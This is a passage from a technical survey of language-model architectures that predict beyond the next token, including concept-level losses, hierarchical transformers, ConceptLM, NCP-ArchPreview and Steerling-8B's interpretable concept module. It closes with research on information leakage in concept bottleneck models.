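The longer horizon helped on the kind of path-finding task on which Semformer had succeeded. When there were two paths to choose from, models trained to predict the next token or the next two tokens failed to generalize, while the bag-of-words version solved every test case. But a list of all the coming tokens can include irrelevant ones. Mahajan and colleagues also trained models to write several unrelated groups of items, where only the current group was predictable. The bag-of-words target sped up learning only when there were six or fewer groups, while the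 learned summary helped for every number of groups tested.

They then trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens. The table gives accuracy on two sets of science questions and the share of maths and programming problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Training target | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K (maths) | MATH | MBPP (code) | HumanEval+ (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
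| Next token | 71.8% | 53.1% | 71.6% | 34.2% | 65.7% | 47.8% |
| Also the token after next | 73.6% | 55.2% | 67.8% | 30.9% | 67.2% | 54.1% |
| Bag of words, 12 tokens | 73.7% | 56.2% | 69.9% | 33.1% | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Bag of words, 100 tokens | 66.2% | 45.9% | 71.4% | 33.1% | 67.1% | 50.0% |
| Learned summary | 76.6% | 55.9% | 70.5% | 35.1% | 68.3% | 54.1% |

The 100-token bag of words did worse than ordinary training on both sets of science questions, so a longer horizon was not enough by itself. The learned summary beat ordinary training on every test except GSM8K. Its results were more mixed at 3 billion parameters, where a form of multi-token prediction used by DeepSeek did better on science questions and code.

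The learned summary roughly doubles the computation needed for training, because the reverse model is as large as the main one. Mahajan and colleagues don't compare it with an ordinary model given twice the computation. They mention creative writing as a weakness of next-token prediction, but their large experiments don't test it. The head's prediction doesn't feed into the text, so any plan this training encourages stays in the hidden states, where it would be hard to read.

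### Rewarding words with similar meanings

Iyer and colleagues object that ordinary training treats "mom" as an error when the text has "mother". For each noun in a sentence, they collected synonyms or broader terms from the WordNet dictionary or from a language model. They then trained Llama-3-8B further on about 8,000 sentences per dataset. One method repeats each sentence with every alternative noun, and the other changes the loss to the average over all the alternatives:

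$$L = -\frac{1}{|T^*|}\sum_{w \in T^*} \log p(w \mid S)$$

where $S$ is the preceding text and $T^*$ is the set of acceptable nouns. This loss is lowest when all the alternatives are equally likely, which is a problem if they aren't really equivalent. One of the researchers' own examples lists "pie" and "cookie" as synonyms of "cake".

The version that repeated sentences with broader terms from the language model had the lowest perplexity on every test set. Iyer and colleagues also report better results than ordinary training on seven classification benchmarks, but their detailed scores are mixed. On a test of logical inference, several concept-trained models scored about 35%, while Llama without the extra training scored 80%. On detecting fake news, the best concept models beat the best ordinary ones by only about half a point. Iyer and colleagues also tested eight concept methods but only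 two ordinary ones with the same amount of extra training, so the concept methods had more chances to produce a high score.

Conceptizer uses a fixed list of 9,061 concepts, each a set of words that can replace one another in some context. One set includes "safety", "protection" and "security". After "practice the following sun", a small Llama model gives "safety" and "protection" a probability of 32% each. If the text continues with "safety", next-token training lowers the probability of "protection" as if it were a mistake. Zheng and Shani instead convert the token probabilities into concept probabilities:

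$$p_{\text{concept}}(c) = \sum_{v} \omega_{vc}\; p_{\text{token}}(v)$$

The weight $\omega_{vc}$ divides each token's probability equally among the concepts it belongs to. An extra loss moves the resulting concept probabilities toward a target based on the actual word and the synonyms that fit the sentence. This loss therefore rewards the words in a concept jointly, whereas Iyer and colleagues' loss rewards each alternative separately.

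Zheng and Shani trained nine models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. At positions with a concept target in unseen text, Conceptizer gave the actual word 2.6 to 3.8 times as much probability as further next-token training did. But those positions made up at most 0.24% of the training text, and perplexity on all tokens was worse, at 19.31 against 17.85 for the smallest Llama model. Conceptizer scored best on science questions in eight of the nine models, and on sentiment tasks also in eight. On science questions, it beat further next-token training by 0.5 to 1.9 points.

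Those scores may have improved for some reason other than the shared meaning. Zheng and Shani also tried putting the extra weight on the real word alone. That version did about as well on the science and sentiment tasks, though it gave the word's synonyms less probability and had higher perplexity overall.

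## Hierarchical transformers: sentence memories and next-concept prediction

CoCoMix predicts concepts at every token, whereas hierarchical transformers contain a module that runs only once per group of tokens. This module looks like a natural place for a plan because it works with larger units and can finish its step before the model writes the next group. Several of these systems call their groups concepts, but in most of them a concept covers about four tokens, or roughly three English words.

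### Encoder, slower module and decoder

The designs share three parts. A token encoder computes a hidden state for each token, and the model merges the hidden states of each group of tokens into one vector. A second transformer, the slower module, processes the shorter sequence of group vectors. A token decoder then combines the slower module's output with the encoder's hidden states to predict the next token.

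Grouping tokens saves a lot of computation. With four tokens per group, a 600-token flood report becomes 150 vectors. Attention compares pairs of positions, so the number of possible pairs falls from 360,000 to 22,500, a factor of 16. The feed-forward layers process each position separately, so they need a quarter of the computation. A designer can use the saved computation for a larger module.

Early hierarchical transformers used very small groups of text. *Hierarchical Transformers Are More Efficient Language Models* (Nawrot, Tworkowski and colleagues, 2021) described Hourglass, which merges two to four characters at a time. In one 12-layer version, the middle eight layers worked on groups of three characters. This version predicted Wikipedia text better than an ordinary eight-layer model (1.111 bits per character against 1.151) and trained about 20% faster.

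*MEGABYTE* (Yu, Simig and colleagues, 2023) uses fixed patches of bytes, four or eight per patch in the paper's examples. A byte is about one English letter. A large global model processes the patches and a small local model writes the bytes. Yu and colleagues explain that the local model is necessary because a system that chose each letter independently might write "cag" or "dot" when the next patch could equally well be "cat" or "dog". The local model chooses the first letter and then chooses later letters to match. The newer systems also rely on this arrangement, since their slower modules can leave a choice open for the decoder to make.

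Fixed groups cut words at arbitrary points. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) addresses this with H-Net, a model that learns where to place the boundaries. Its groups average 4.5 to 5 bytes, about the size of an ordinary token. With equal data and computation, H-Net predicted text better than a standard token model. Hwang and colleagues also stacked two stages of grouping, and suggest that further stages could group text into clauses and sentences.

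Learned boundaries don't always follow words. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) shows a 1.3-billion-parameter H-Net splitting "checking" into "ch" and "ecking", and grouping "ecking" with "the". *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) still uses the basic layout.

### A memory of whole sentences

*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) introduces Thought Gestalt, a model whose larger unit is an actual sentence, averaging about 25 tokens in the paper's Wikipedia data. Unlike Large Concept Models, which use sentence vectors from a frozen encoder, Thought Gestalt learns its sentence vectors along with the rest of the model.

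After the model writes a sentence, such as "Volunteers brought thirty families out by boat," it takes the hidden state at the end-of-sentence marker from the seventh of its 12 layers and passes it through a linear layer. This produces a single vector, with 768 numbers in the largest version, which the model adds to a memory of the 40 most recent sentences. Forty sentences are about 1,000 tokens, close to the 1,024-token window of the GPT-2 baseline.

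While writing the next sentence, the model can attend directly only to the words of that sentence. Half of its layers do this, and the other half attend to the memory:

$$\text{Attn} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(\mathbf{H}W_Q)(KW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) V W_V$$

Here $\mathbf{H}$ holds the current sentence's hidden states, $V$ the stored sentence vectors, and $K$ the same vectors with their positions added. The $W$ matrices are learned, and $d_h$ is the length of each query. Each token receives an average of the stored sentences, weighted by how well its query matches each sentence's key. The previous sentence's vector also replaces the usual start-of-sentence token, so the first word has some context nearby.

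The model can access earlier sentences only through the memory. If the damage paragraph states that forty houses were ruined, the cost paragraph can use that number only if a sentence vector has stored it. The model learns what to store from the next-token loss on later sentences, with no separate loss for storage. Gradients from that loss pass back through the memory and adjust the weights that produced the earlier vectors. When Borazjanizadeh and McClelland blocked these gradients in a model trained on 30 million tokens, perplexity rose from 29.8 to 35.0.

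The table compares models of about 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings, after training on 50 million tokens.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-2 with sentence markers in the text | 23.7 |
| GPT-2 restricted to one summary token per earlier sentence | 31.9 |
| Thought Gestalt with fixed spans of 25 tokens | 24.7 |
| Thought Gestalt with fixed spans of 75 tokens | 24.2 |
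| Thought Gestalt with sentences | 23.2 |

The fixed spans are the most informative control because they keep the memory and change only where the text is divided. With them, the model did slightly worse than GPT-2, so its advantage depends on storing whole sentences. Part of that advantage comes from knowing where sentences end, since adding sentence-boundary markers to GPT-2 closed more than a third of the gap.

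Borazjanizadeh and McClelland estimate from fitted curves that GPT-2 would need 5–8% more data or 33–42% more parameters to match their model. The parameter figure is larger partly because, at these sizes, loss falls more slowly with extra parameters than with extra data. They compared model sizes only up to 21 million parameters. Their model must also process sentences in order during training, because each sentence depends on the vectors from earlier ones, so it loses some of the parallel computation that makes ordinary transformers fast to train.

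They also tested whether the model could reverse a relationship. After "The son of Michael is John", it had to continue "The father of John is". With 12 million training tokens, the model typically gave the wrong name about 12 times the probability of the right one. With 50 million, the ratio fell to about three. GPT-2 did not improve steadily in this way, but both models still gave the wrong name a higher probability.

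Thought Gestalt comes closer than its relatives to working in units that a writer would recognise, but it creates each sentence's vector after the sentence is finished. Training encourages the vector to keep whatever helps with later sentences, and some of that may hint at what comes next. However, the system does not predict the next sentence before writing it, so the vectors are a memory rather than an explicit plan.

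### Dynamic Large Concept Models

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Large Concept Models*, applied H-Net's idea to tokens. Ten encoder layers process the tokens, 16 wider layers process the groups, and six decoder layers predict the next token. The model starts a new group where neighbouring hidden states differ strongly. It calculates a boundary score at token $t$:

$$p_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\mathbf{q}_{t-1}\cdot \mathbf{k}_t}{\|\mathbf{q}_{t-1}\|\,\|\mathbf{k}_t\|}\right)$$

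where $\mathbf{q}_{t-1}$ and $\mathbf{k}_t$ are learned projections of the two hidden states. The score is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions. At 0.5 or above, a new group begins. The model then averages the hidden states in each group.

In the main version, a group averages about four tokens. In a passage about making coffee, "my morning coffee routine lately" is one group, while "It's" and "funny how something" are two others. A version that targets eight tokens per group keeps longer phrases together but also produces groups such as "was fine, but a". Many groups don't match a phrase that a person might pick out.

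Keeping the groups at the intended size proved difficult. Merging tokens discards detail, so the next-token loss favors smaller groups, and Qu and colleagues had to add a second loss to counteract it. In one experiment, the learned boundaries first reduced 8,192 tokens to about 2,000 groups, but the number later rose to about 4,300. Applying the size target to a whole batch of texts instead of each text separately helped, since repetitive passages could then have longer groups than dense ones. The average was 3.92 tokens per group with the batch target and 3.15 with separate targets, against a goal of four.

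As published, the formula lets a token use the average of its own group, which includes later tokens. The description doesn't say whether the working model prevents this, but the model presumably does, since otherwise it would have access to the tokens it is being trained to predict.

Qu and colleagues report an average gain of 2.69 percentage points on 12 multiple-choice tests after training on a trillion tokens. But the 12 scores they list for their model average 42.2%, not the stated 43.9%. The baseline's average is 41.2%, so the gain is about one point. They also call the baseline parameter-matched, though it has 1.3 billion parameters and their model has 2.3 billion. Their model has a modest advantage with similar computation per token, but some or all of that advantage could come from its larger size.

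In a separate comparison, the grouped model did better than an ordinary one on the first few tokens of each group and worse on some middle tokens. A plan should help most at the start of a phrase. However, the model is trained only on next-token prediction and the group-size target, so the slower module never has to predict the next group.

### ConceptLM: predicting the next four tokens as a vector

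ConceptLM adds that missing target. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, use fixed groups of four tokens. If every word and full stop in the flood report is one token, the rescue sentence divides as "Volunteers brought thirty families" and "out by boat." The model writes the second group as follows:

1. The encoder computes hidden states for the first four tokens.
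2. The model averages them to get the concept $\mathbf{c}_1$.
3. Two transformer layers, which make up the slower module, use $\mathbf{c}_1$ and any earlier concepts to predict the next one, $\hat{\mathbf{c}}_2$.
4. The model adds $\hat{\mathbf{c}}_2$ to the hidden states from which it will predict "out", "by", "boat" and the full stop.
5. The remaining layers predict those tokens one at a time.

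Adding a word to the start of the sentence would change every group. With "Yesterday" in front, the first group would become "Yesterday volunteers brought thirty". The encoder is also very shallow, with a single layer in most versions. In the main GPT-2 version, the slower module comes before the first layer, so a concept there is closer to an average of four word vectors than to a summary of an idea.

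### Product quantization

Liu and colleagues build the concepts with product quantization. The model cuts each concept vector into equal slices and replaces each slice with the nearest entry from that slice's own codebook of $N$ entries. The quantized concept $\mathbf{d}$ is the chosen entries joined end to end. In the smallest GPT-2 version, a vector of 768 numbers becomes 12 slices of 64 numbers, with 64 entries per codebook. The system stores only 768 short vectors, but they can form $64^{12} \approx 4.7 \times 10^{21}$ combinations. The quantized Large Concept Models also used many codebooks, but each one corrected the error left by the last instead of encoding a separate slice.

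With so many combinations, the codes can hold a lot of information, but they don't have to be abstract. Liu and colleagues point out that there are only about $6 \times 10^{18}$ possible sequences of four tokens, far fewer than the possible combinations of codes. In principle, the codes could record the exact wording of every group.

The model doesn't choose one code per slice when it predicts. For slice $s$, it gives each entry $\mathbf{e}^s_n$ a weight $w^s_n$ and adds up the weighted entries:

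$$\hat{\mathbf{c}}^s = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w^s_n\, \mathbf{e}^s_n$$

If two entries in a slice each get a weight of 0.5, the result is their midpoint, which may be unlike any entry in the codebook. Training requires this averaging because a small change in a weight then changes the output only slightly, whereas switching from one code to another changes it abruptly. Averaging also makes the prediction a continuous plan, even though the codebook is discrete.

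### Three losses and a shift

Training adds three losses with equal weight. The first fits the codebooks to the concepts:

$$L_{\text{VQ}} = \|\text{sg}(\mathbf{c}) - \mathbf{d}\|^2 + \beta\,\|\mathbf{c} - \text{sg}(\mathbf{d})\|^2$$

The symbol sg marks a value that the loss treats as fixed. The first term moves the chosen codebook entries toward the real concept. The second term would move the concept toward its entries, but Liu and colleagues say this loss leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

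The second loss trains the model to predict the next concept. If a text has $M$ groups, it is the average squared error

$$L_{\text{NCP}} = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=2}^{M}\|\hat{\mathbf{c}}_m - \mathbf{c}_m\|^2$$

The target is the unquantized average of the four hidden states. Squared error again favors a blend of the possible continuations, but here the decoder can still generate just one of them. The third loss, $L_{\text{NTP}}$, is ordinary next-token prediction.

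The model must not use a predicted concept too early. It computes $\hat{\mathbf{c}}_2$ from all of the first four tokens. If it added $\hat{\mathbf{c}}_2$ to the hidden state of "Volunteers", where the task is to predict "brought", information about "brought" would already be in the input. The model would do very well in training and fail in use, when "brought" doesn't exist yet. ConceptLM therefore moves the predictions three places to the right. For groups of $k$ tokens, the vector added at position $t$ is

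$$\mathbf{b}_t = \begin{cases} \mathbf{0} & \text{if } t < k \\ \hat{\mathbf{c}}_{\lfloor t/k \rfloor + 1} & \text{if } t \ge k \end{cases}$$

With $k = 4$, the first three positions receive nothing. Position 4 ("families"), where the model predicts "out", receives $\hat{\mathbf{c}}_2$, as do the next three positions, where the model predicts the rest of the group. Nawrot and colleagues had shown for Hourglass that a shift of $k-1$ places is the smallest that prevents the leak.

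### ConceptLM's results against matched models

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of four sizes on 8 billion tokens of web text. The parameter-matched models replace ConceptLM's two concept layers with two extra ordinary layers, so they need more computation. ContextLM, an earlier model by some of the same researchers, has a slower module but no codebook or explicit concept target. Accuracy is the average over nine tests.

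| GPT-2 size | Perplexity: ordinary | Parameter-matched | ContextLM | ConceptLM | Accuracy: parameter-matched | ConceptLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 22.04 | 21.22 | 20.68 | 20.56 | 38.4% | 38.9% |
| 355M | 17.97 | 17.67 | 17.03 | 16.81 | 41.4% | 42.3% |
| 774M | 16.01 | 15.89 | 15.41 | 15.20 | 42.8% | 44.0% |
| 1.5B | 14.99 | 14.94 | 14.60 | 14.40 | 43.5% | 45.1% |

ConceptLM's perplexity was 3% to 5% lower than the parameter-matched model's at every size, so extra weights don't explain its gains. ContextLM achieved most of the same improvement, so the slower module seems to matter more than predicting concepts from a codebook.

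An experiment with a 160-million-parameter model supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and removed training losses. Perplexity on the first of four test sets was 12.64 both with next-token prediction alone and with all three losses. Average accuracy rose from 39.6% to 40.3% with all three. WinoGrande contributed most to the increase, and the version trained only on next tokens scored 50.7% there, close to guessing. Adding concept prediction without the loss that fits the codebooks worsened perplexity to 13.21.

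Adding the module to an existing model had little effect on test scores. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a further 9.6 billion tokens, and the ConceptLM version averaged 47.6% on four tests, compared with 47.2% for the parameter-matched version and 47.5% for the original model with the same extra training. The practical benefit was faster training, which took 71 hours instead of the 80 that the parameter-matched version needed.

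Liu and colleagues describe the design as implicitly planning before it writes. They found that its advantage in predicting text grew as training passages got longer, from 512 to 2,048 tokens, which suggests that the module helps the model use distant context. They did not test the model on writing long texts, so their results don't show whether the design makes such texts more coherent.

### NCP-ArchPreview: 5.73 trillion tokens

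In September 2026, a larger group that included researchers from the same laboratory published a much bigger version in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, 2026). They started from the design of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 32 layers, split the layers into a 16-layer encoder and a 16-layer decoder, and put eight concept layers between them. The resulting model has 8.9 billion parameters. Each concept still covers four tokens, but is now an average of hidden states from halfway through the original network, which have much more context than ConceptLM's. Each concept has 32 slices, with 128 entries per codebook.

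The team trained the model on the same 5.73 trillion tokens as OLMo-3-7B. It reached OLMo's final loss after 51.3% of those tokens and finished with a loss 0.091 lower, or about 9% lower perplexity. A second stage added 100 billion tokens of selected data. The table gives average benchmark scores in percent.

| | First stage: OLMo-3-7B | NCP-ArchPreview | Second stage: OLMo-3-7B | NCP-ArchPreview |
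|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 46.59 | 49.04 | 56.98 | 57.57 |
| Mathematics | 20.79 | 24.54 | 55.63 | 57.39 |
| Code | 25.15 | 27.79 | 39.42 | 38.77 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 54.50 | 56.73 | 58.32 | 59.94 |

The new model's lead shrank from 2.45 points after the first stage to 0.59 after the second, and it fell slightly behind on code. The team suggests this is because code made up only about 10% of the second-stage data.

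OLMo-3-7B is also the smaller model, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the design. The team therefore trained larger versions of OLMo as controls, though only on the first 200 billion tokens, less than 4% of the full run. A concept layer has as many parameters as an ordinary layer but runs a quarter as often, so eight concept layers use about as much computation as two ordinary ones.

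| Model | Parameters, in ordinary layers | Computation, in ordinary layers | Training loss compared with NCP-ArchPreview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 32 | 32 | Higher |
| Compute-matched OLMo | 34 | 34 | Higher |
| Parameter-matched OLMo | 40 | 40 | Slightly lower |
| NCP-ArchPreview | 40 | 34 | – |

NCP-ArchPreview clearly beat the compute-matched model but only approached the parameter-matched one, using 85% as much computation as the latter. This supports the claim that the design is efficient, but it doesn't show that concepts let a model learn something an ordinary model of the same size can't. The main comparison may also reflect a difference in training method, because the team used the newer Muon optimizer instead of AdamW, which is usual for OLMo models. The controls all used the same training recipe.

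Some of NCP-ArchPreview's improvement comes from extra connections, unrelated to concepts, that let each layer draw on the outputs of many earlier layers. In a 1-billion-parameter version, these connections lowered the loss by 0.032. The team also added them to an ordinary 3-billion-parameter OLMo and compared it with a concept model that needs about the same computation. The concept model's loss was only 0.0098 lower, or about 1% in perplexity, and it had more parameters. The two experiments differ in model size and in how they average the loss, but the connections seem to account for a large share of the gain.

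The concepts affect what the model writes. The team trained only the codebooks and the layers that predict weights for their entries, 17 million parameters in all, on mathematics and froze the rest of the model. The average score on two maths tests rose from 30.56% to 34.83%, compared with 33.71% for LoRA adapters with the same number of trainable parameters.

### Whether people can read the predicted concepts

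No one appears to have tested whether people can interpret the concepts in ConceptLM or NCP-ArchPreview. Liu and colleagues measured how often the model uses each codebook entry and found that it uses nearly all of them. This rules out a common failure in which the model uses only a few entries, but it doesn't show what any entry means.

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) fits a codebook to the hidden states of a finished model and describes each code by the tokens assigned to it. The same method could be tried on NCP-ArchPreview, but there would be 4,096 entries to describe. Each covers one slice of a vector, and nothing in training encourages the slices to divide that vector by meaning. Even with every entry described, the prediction would be a mixture of up to 128 entries in every slice. A mixture of "boat" and "helicopter" entries might reflect uncertainty between the two, or it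 might be the best available approximation of something else.

It may be easier to search for real four-token passages whose vectors lie closest to the predicted one, then ask people what they expect the model to write. Even if that worked, it would reveal only the next few words. NCP-ArchPreview would make about 150 such predictions during the flood report, and none would have to indicate that the rescue comes before the cost. The decoder also receives the ordinary hidden states and other outputs of the concept module, so it can write words that the predicted concept didn't specify.

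## Steerling-8B and information leakage through concept bottlenecks

ConceptLM and NCP-ArchPreview form their concepts during training. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, instead named about 34,000 concepts before training began. In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that divides its hidden states into these concepts just before the output. Each concept is a topic, tone or other attribute of a passage, and the model gives it a strength at every token. Anyone can then calculate how much each concept raised or lowered a word's score. But a concept may also leak information that its name doesn't cover.

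### From hidden states to named concepts

According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the names came from about 500 million free-form tags that a language model attached to 44 million short passages. A program grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts. Another model then labelled the training text in chunks, which are about 150 tokens long in ordinary prose.

The company also tested the names on people, who saw only the words typical of each concept. These people found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and noise in 17%. In a blind comparison, raters gave the company's names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names written by people. These results suggest that most names suit the training text, but they don't show what the model's own activations mean.

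Steerling-8B writes by filling in blanks. It starts with a block of 64 blank positions, fills them over several steps in any order, and moves on to the next block. At each position, the network computes a hidden state $h$ as usual. One small network then gives each known concept an activation between 0 and 1, and another does the same for 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no names during training. Every concept also has a learned vector, and the model adds these up:

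$$\bar h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $k_i$ and $K_i$ are the activation and vector of a known concept, and $u_j$ and $U_j$ are those of a discovered one. The residual $\varepsilon$ corrects for whatever the concepts miss. The finished model uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones at each position.

The output layer is linear, so the logit of a word $y$, the raw score that determines its probability, is also a sum:

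$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

where $W_y$ is the output layer's vector for that word. Suppose the flood report has reached "The town opened its school as a" and the model is about to fill in "shelter". With invented numbers, the sum might look like this:

| Part | Activation | Effect on "shelter" at full activation | Contribution |
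|---|---|---|---|
| Known: disaster relief | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Known: schools | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Known: formal tone | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Discovered concept, no name | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Residual | – | – | 0.8 |
| Logit of "shelter" | | | 7.2 |

Adding up each concept's contributions over a whole chunk gives a ranking of concepts. In one of the company's examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets" contributed most to the highlighted part of the answer, and "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address" were also in the top five.

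Training combines the usual loss on missing words with three others. The first compares the known concepts with the chunk labels. Because a label doesn't mark which tokens express the concept, the model calculates the probability that concept $c$ occurs at least once in the chunk:

$$P_c = 1 - \prod_{t}\,(1 - k_{c,t})$$

The first loss is low if a chunk's labelled concept activates strongly at any token in the chunk. For a chunk labelled "rescue", the loss is just as low if the concept activates at a comma as at "boats". The second loss trains the discovered concepts to represent what the known ones leave out, and the third discourages correlation between the two groups.

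### How much the concepts account for

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, states that over 84% of the token-level contribution comes from the concept module. The later report gives 85.1% after the main training and 87.6% after a further stage on selected data. It defines the share as

$$\frac{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y|}{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

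where $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ are the summed vectors of the known and discovered concepts. In the "shelter" example, this comes to 6.4 out of 7.2, or 89%. The known concepts supply only 64%, because the formula counts discovered concepts too. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes how researchers interpret those after training, by looking at the words that each concept's vector favors. That is much like naming the features of a sparse autoencoder.

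Using absolute values can also overstate the module's contribution. If the known concepts added 5 to a logit, the discovered concepts subtracted 4 and the residual added 1, the module's share would be 90%, even though the concepts' net effect would be 1, the same as the residual's.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version of the design that had no residual, so every prediction had to go through concepts. Guide Labs later compared models of roughly a billion parameters with and without the residual. Accuracy on HellaSwag, where guessing scores 25%, levelled off at about 31% without the residual, compared with 36% with it, so the company kept the residual. It reported in its release announcement that removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks, but a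 multiple-choice answer can stay the same while the probabilities behind it change.

The model calculates the residual as $\varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$. The three parts sum to exactly $h$, so the output layer receives the same hidden state as it would in an ordinary model. The module divides information into labelled parts without limiting it, so it is not a true bottleneck. Training only discourages use of the residual, by randomly deleting parts of it at a rate of 10% in the main stage and 30% in the later one.

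### Benchmarks and steering

Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with six open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. All of them are well behind current models. In the table below, the second column is the company's average over seven tests, and the last column leaves out the GSM8K maths problems.

| Model | Average | GSM8K | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
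| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B's lead over the two weakest models comes entirely from GSM8K, where its score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 in the later training stage, which included extra mathematics. The models also differ in training data and computation, so the table doesn't show how much the concept module lowers scores.

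The company's steering tests measure whether a user can make the model write about a chosen concept without changing the prompt. The program adds the concept's vector to the hidden states at the blank positions. A language model then scores the text from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expresses the concept and from 0 to 2 on quality. The harmonic mean of the two scores is low if either score is low.

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. The later report used 72 concepts and a different setup, so only rows from the same test are comparable.

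| Test | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | No steering | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
| | Steering | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |
| Later report, main training only | No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| | Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| | Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Later report, finished model | Steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

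Steering clearly changes the subject of the text but somewhat reduces its quality. Before the model's last training stage, describing the concept in the prompt balanced topic change and quality better than steering did, and it slightly beat even the finished model's steering score. Before that stage, about a third of concepts, generally rarer ones, did not activate at any steering strength. Guide Labs then trained the model to activate whichever concept the program injected and to use words typical of it.

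The company first tried to remove a publishing concept by subtracting its contribution from every logit. This made words such as "Publisher" less likely, but it also made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. The company now subtracts the contribution only from the logits of words that the concept favors.

Steerling-8B doesn't plan paragraphs, because it never predicts the concepts of the next chunk before writing it, even though the chunk labels cover a good part of a paragraph. Its concept activations describe the hidden state that is about to produce a token. Since the model also computes them for blank positions, they might give some warning of words later in the same block, which is up to 64 tokens long. Training doesn't reward them for describing the paragraph after that, so an observer couldn't rely on the "disaster relief" concept appearing while the model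 is still describing damage.

### How soft scores carry extra information

Guide Labs adapted its module from an older design for classifiers. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), one network takes an input and predicts named concepts, such as whether a patient has bone spurs. A second network uses only those concepts to predict a result, such as the severity of arthritis. A developer can train the second network on the correct concept labels (independent training), train it on the first network's predictions (sequential training), or train both networks at once (joint training).

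The predictions are usually soft scores, such as 0.83 for bone spurs, which can carry more information than yes or no. Suppose one hospital's X-rays are slightly darker and its patients are sicker. If the first network scores spurs at that hospital 0.83 and similar spurs elsewhere 0.87, the second network can learn that 0.83 indicates a worse case. A doctor would read both scores as "spurs present" and wouldn't guess that they also identify the hospital.

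*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that learned concepts encode information beyond their definitions. It also found that the natural ways of preventing this do not fully work, so interpreting the final prediction through the concept names is misleading. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt, 2021) traced concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. Its evidence depends on interpretability methods applied after training, which Guide Labs argues are often unreliable.

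Leakage improves results, so developers have a reason to accept it. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez explain in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training the second network on soft probabilities instead of correct labels makes its final predictions more accurate. But it also corrupts the concepts, which makes correcting them by hand less effective. One cause they identify is an incomplete set of concepts. If severity depends on something that no concept covers, the model can pass that information on only by encoding it in the scores of the existing concepts.

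### Measuring leakage

Recent measures use mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which is how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) proposes one such measure and notes that leakage happens, though more weakly, even when each concept is a plain 0 or 1. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), a concept leaks information about the task when

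$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $\hat C_i$ is the predicted concept, $C_i$ its true value and $Y$ the result. In the hospital example, the score of 0.83 tells the second network more about severity than the presence of spurs does.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs for image classification. Concept-task leakage is how much more information predicted concepts carry about the result than their true values do, and inter-concept leakage is how much more they carry about one another.

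| Design | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embeddings (a vector for each concept) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concepts | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based model | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

Giving each concept a vector instead of a single score nearly doubled both kinds of leakage. The figures come from one training run per design, so small differences may be due to chance. The energy-based model scored almost zero because it predicts the result from the image rather than from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore a good sign only if the output depends on the concepts.

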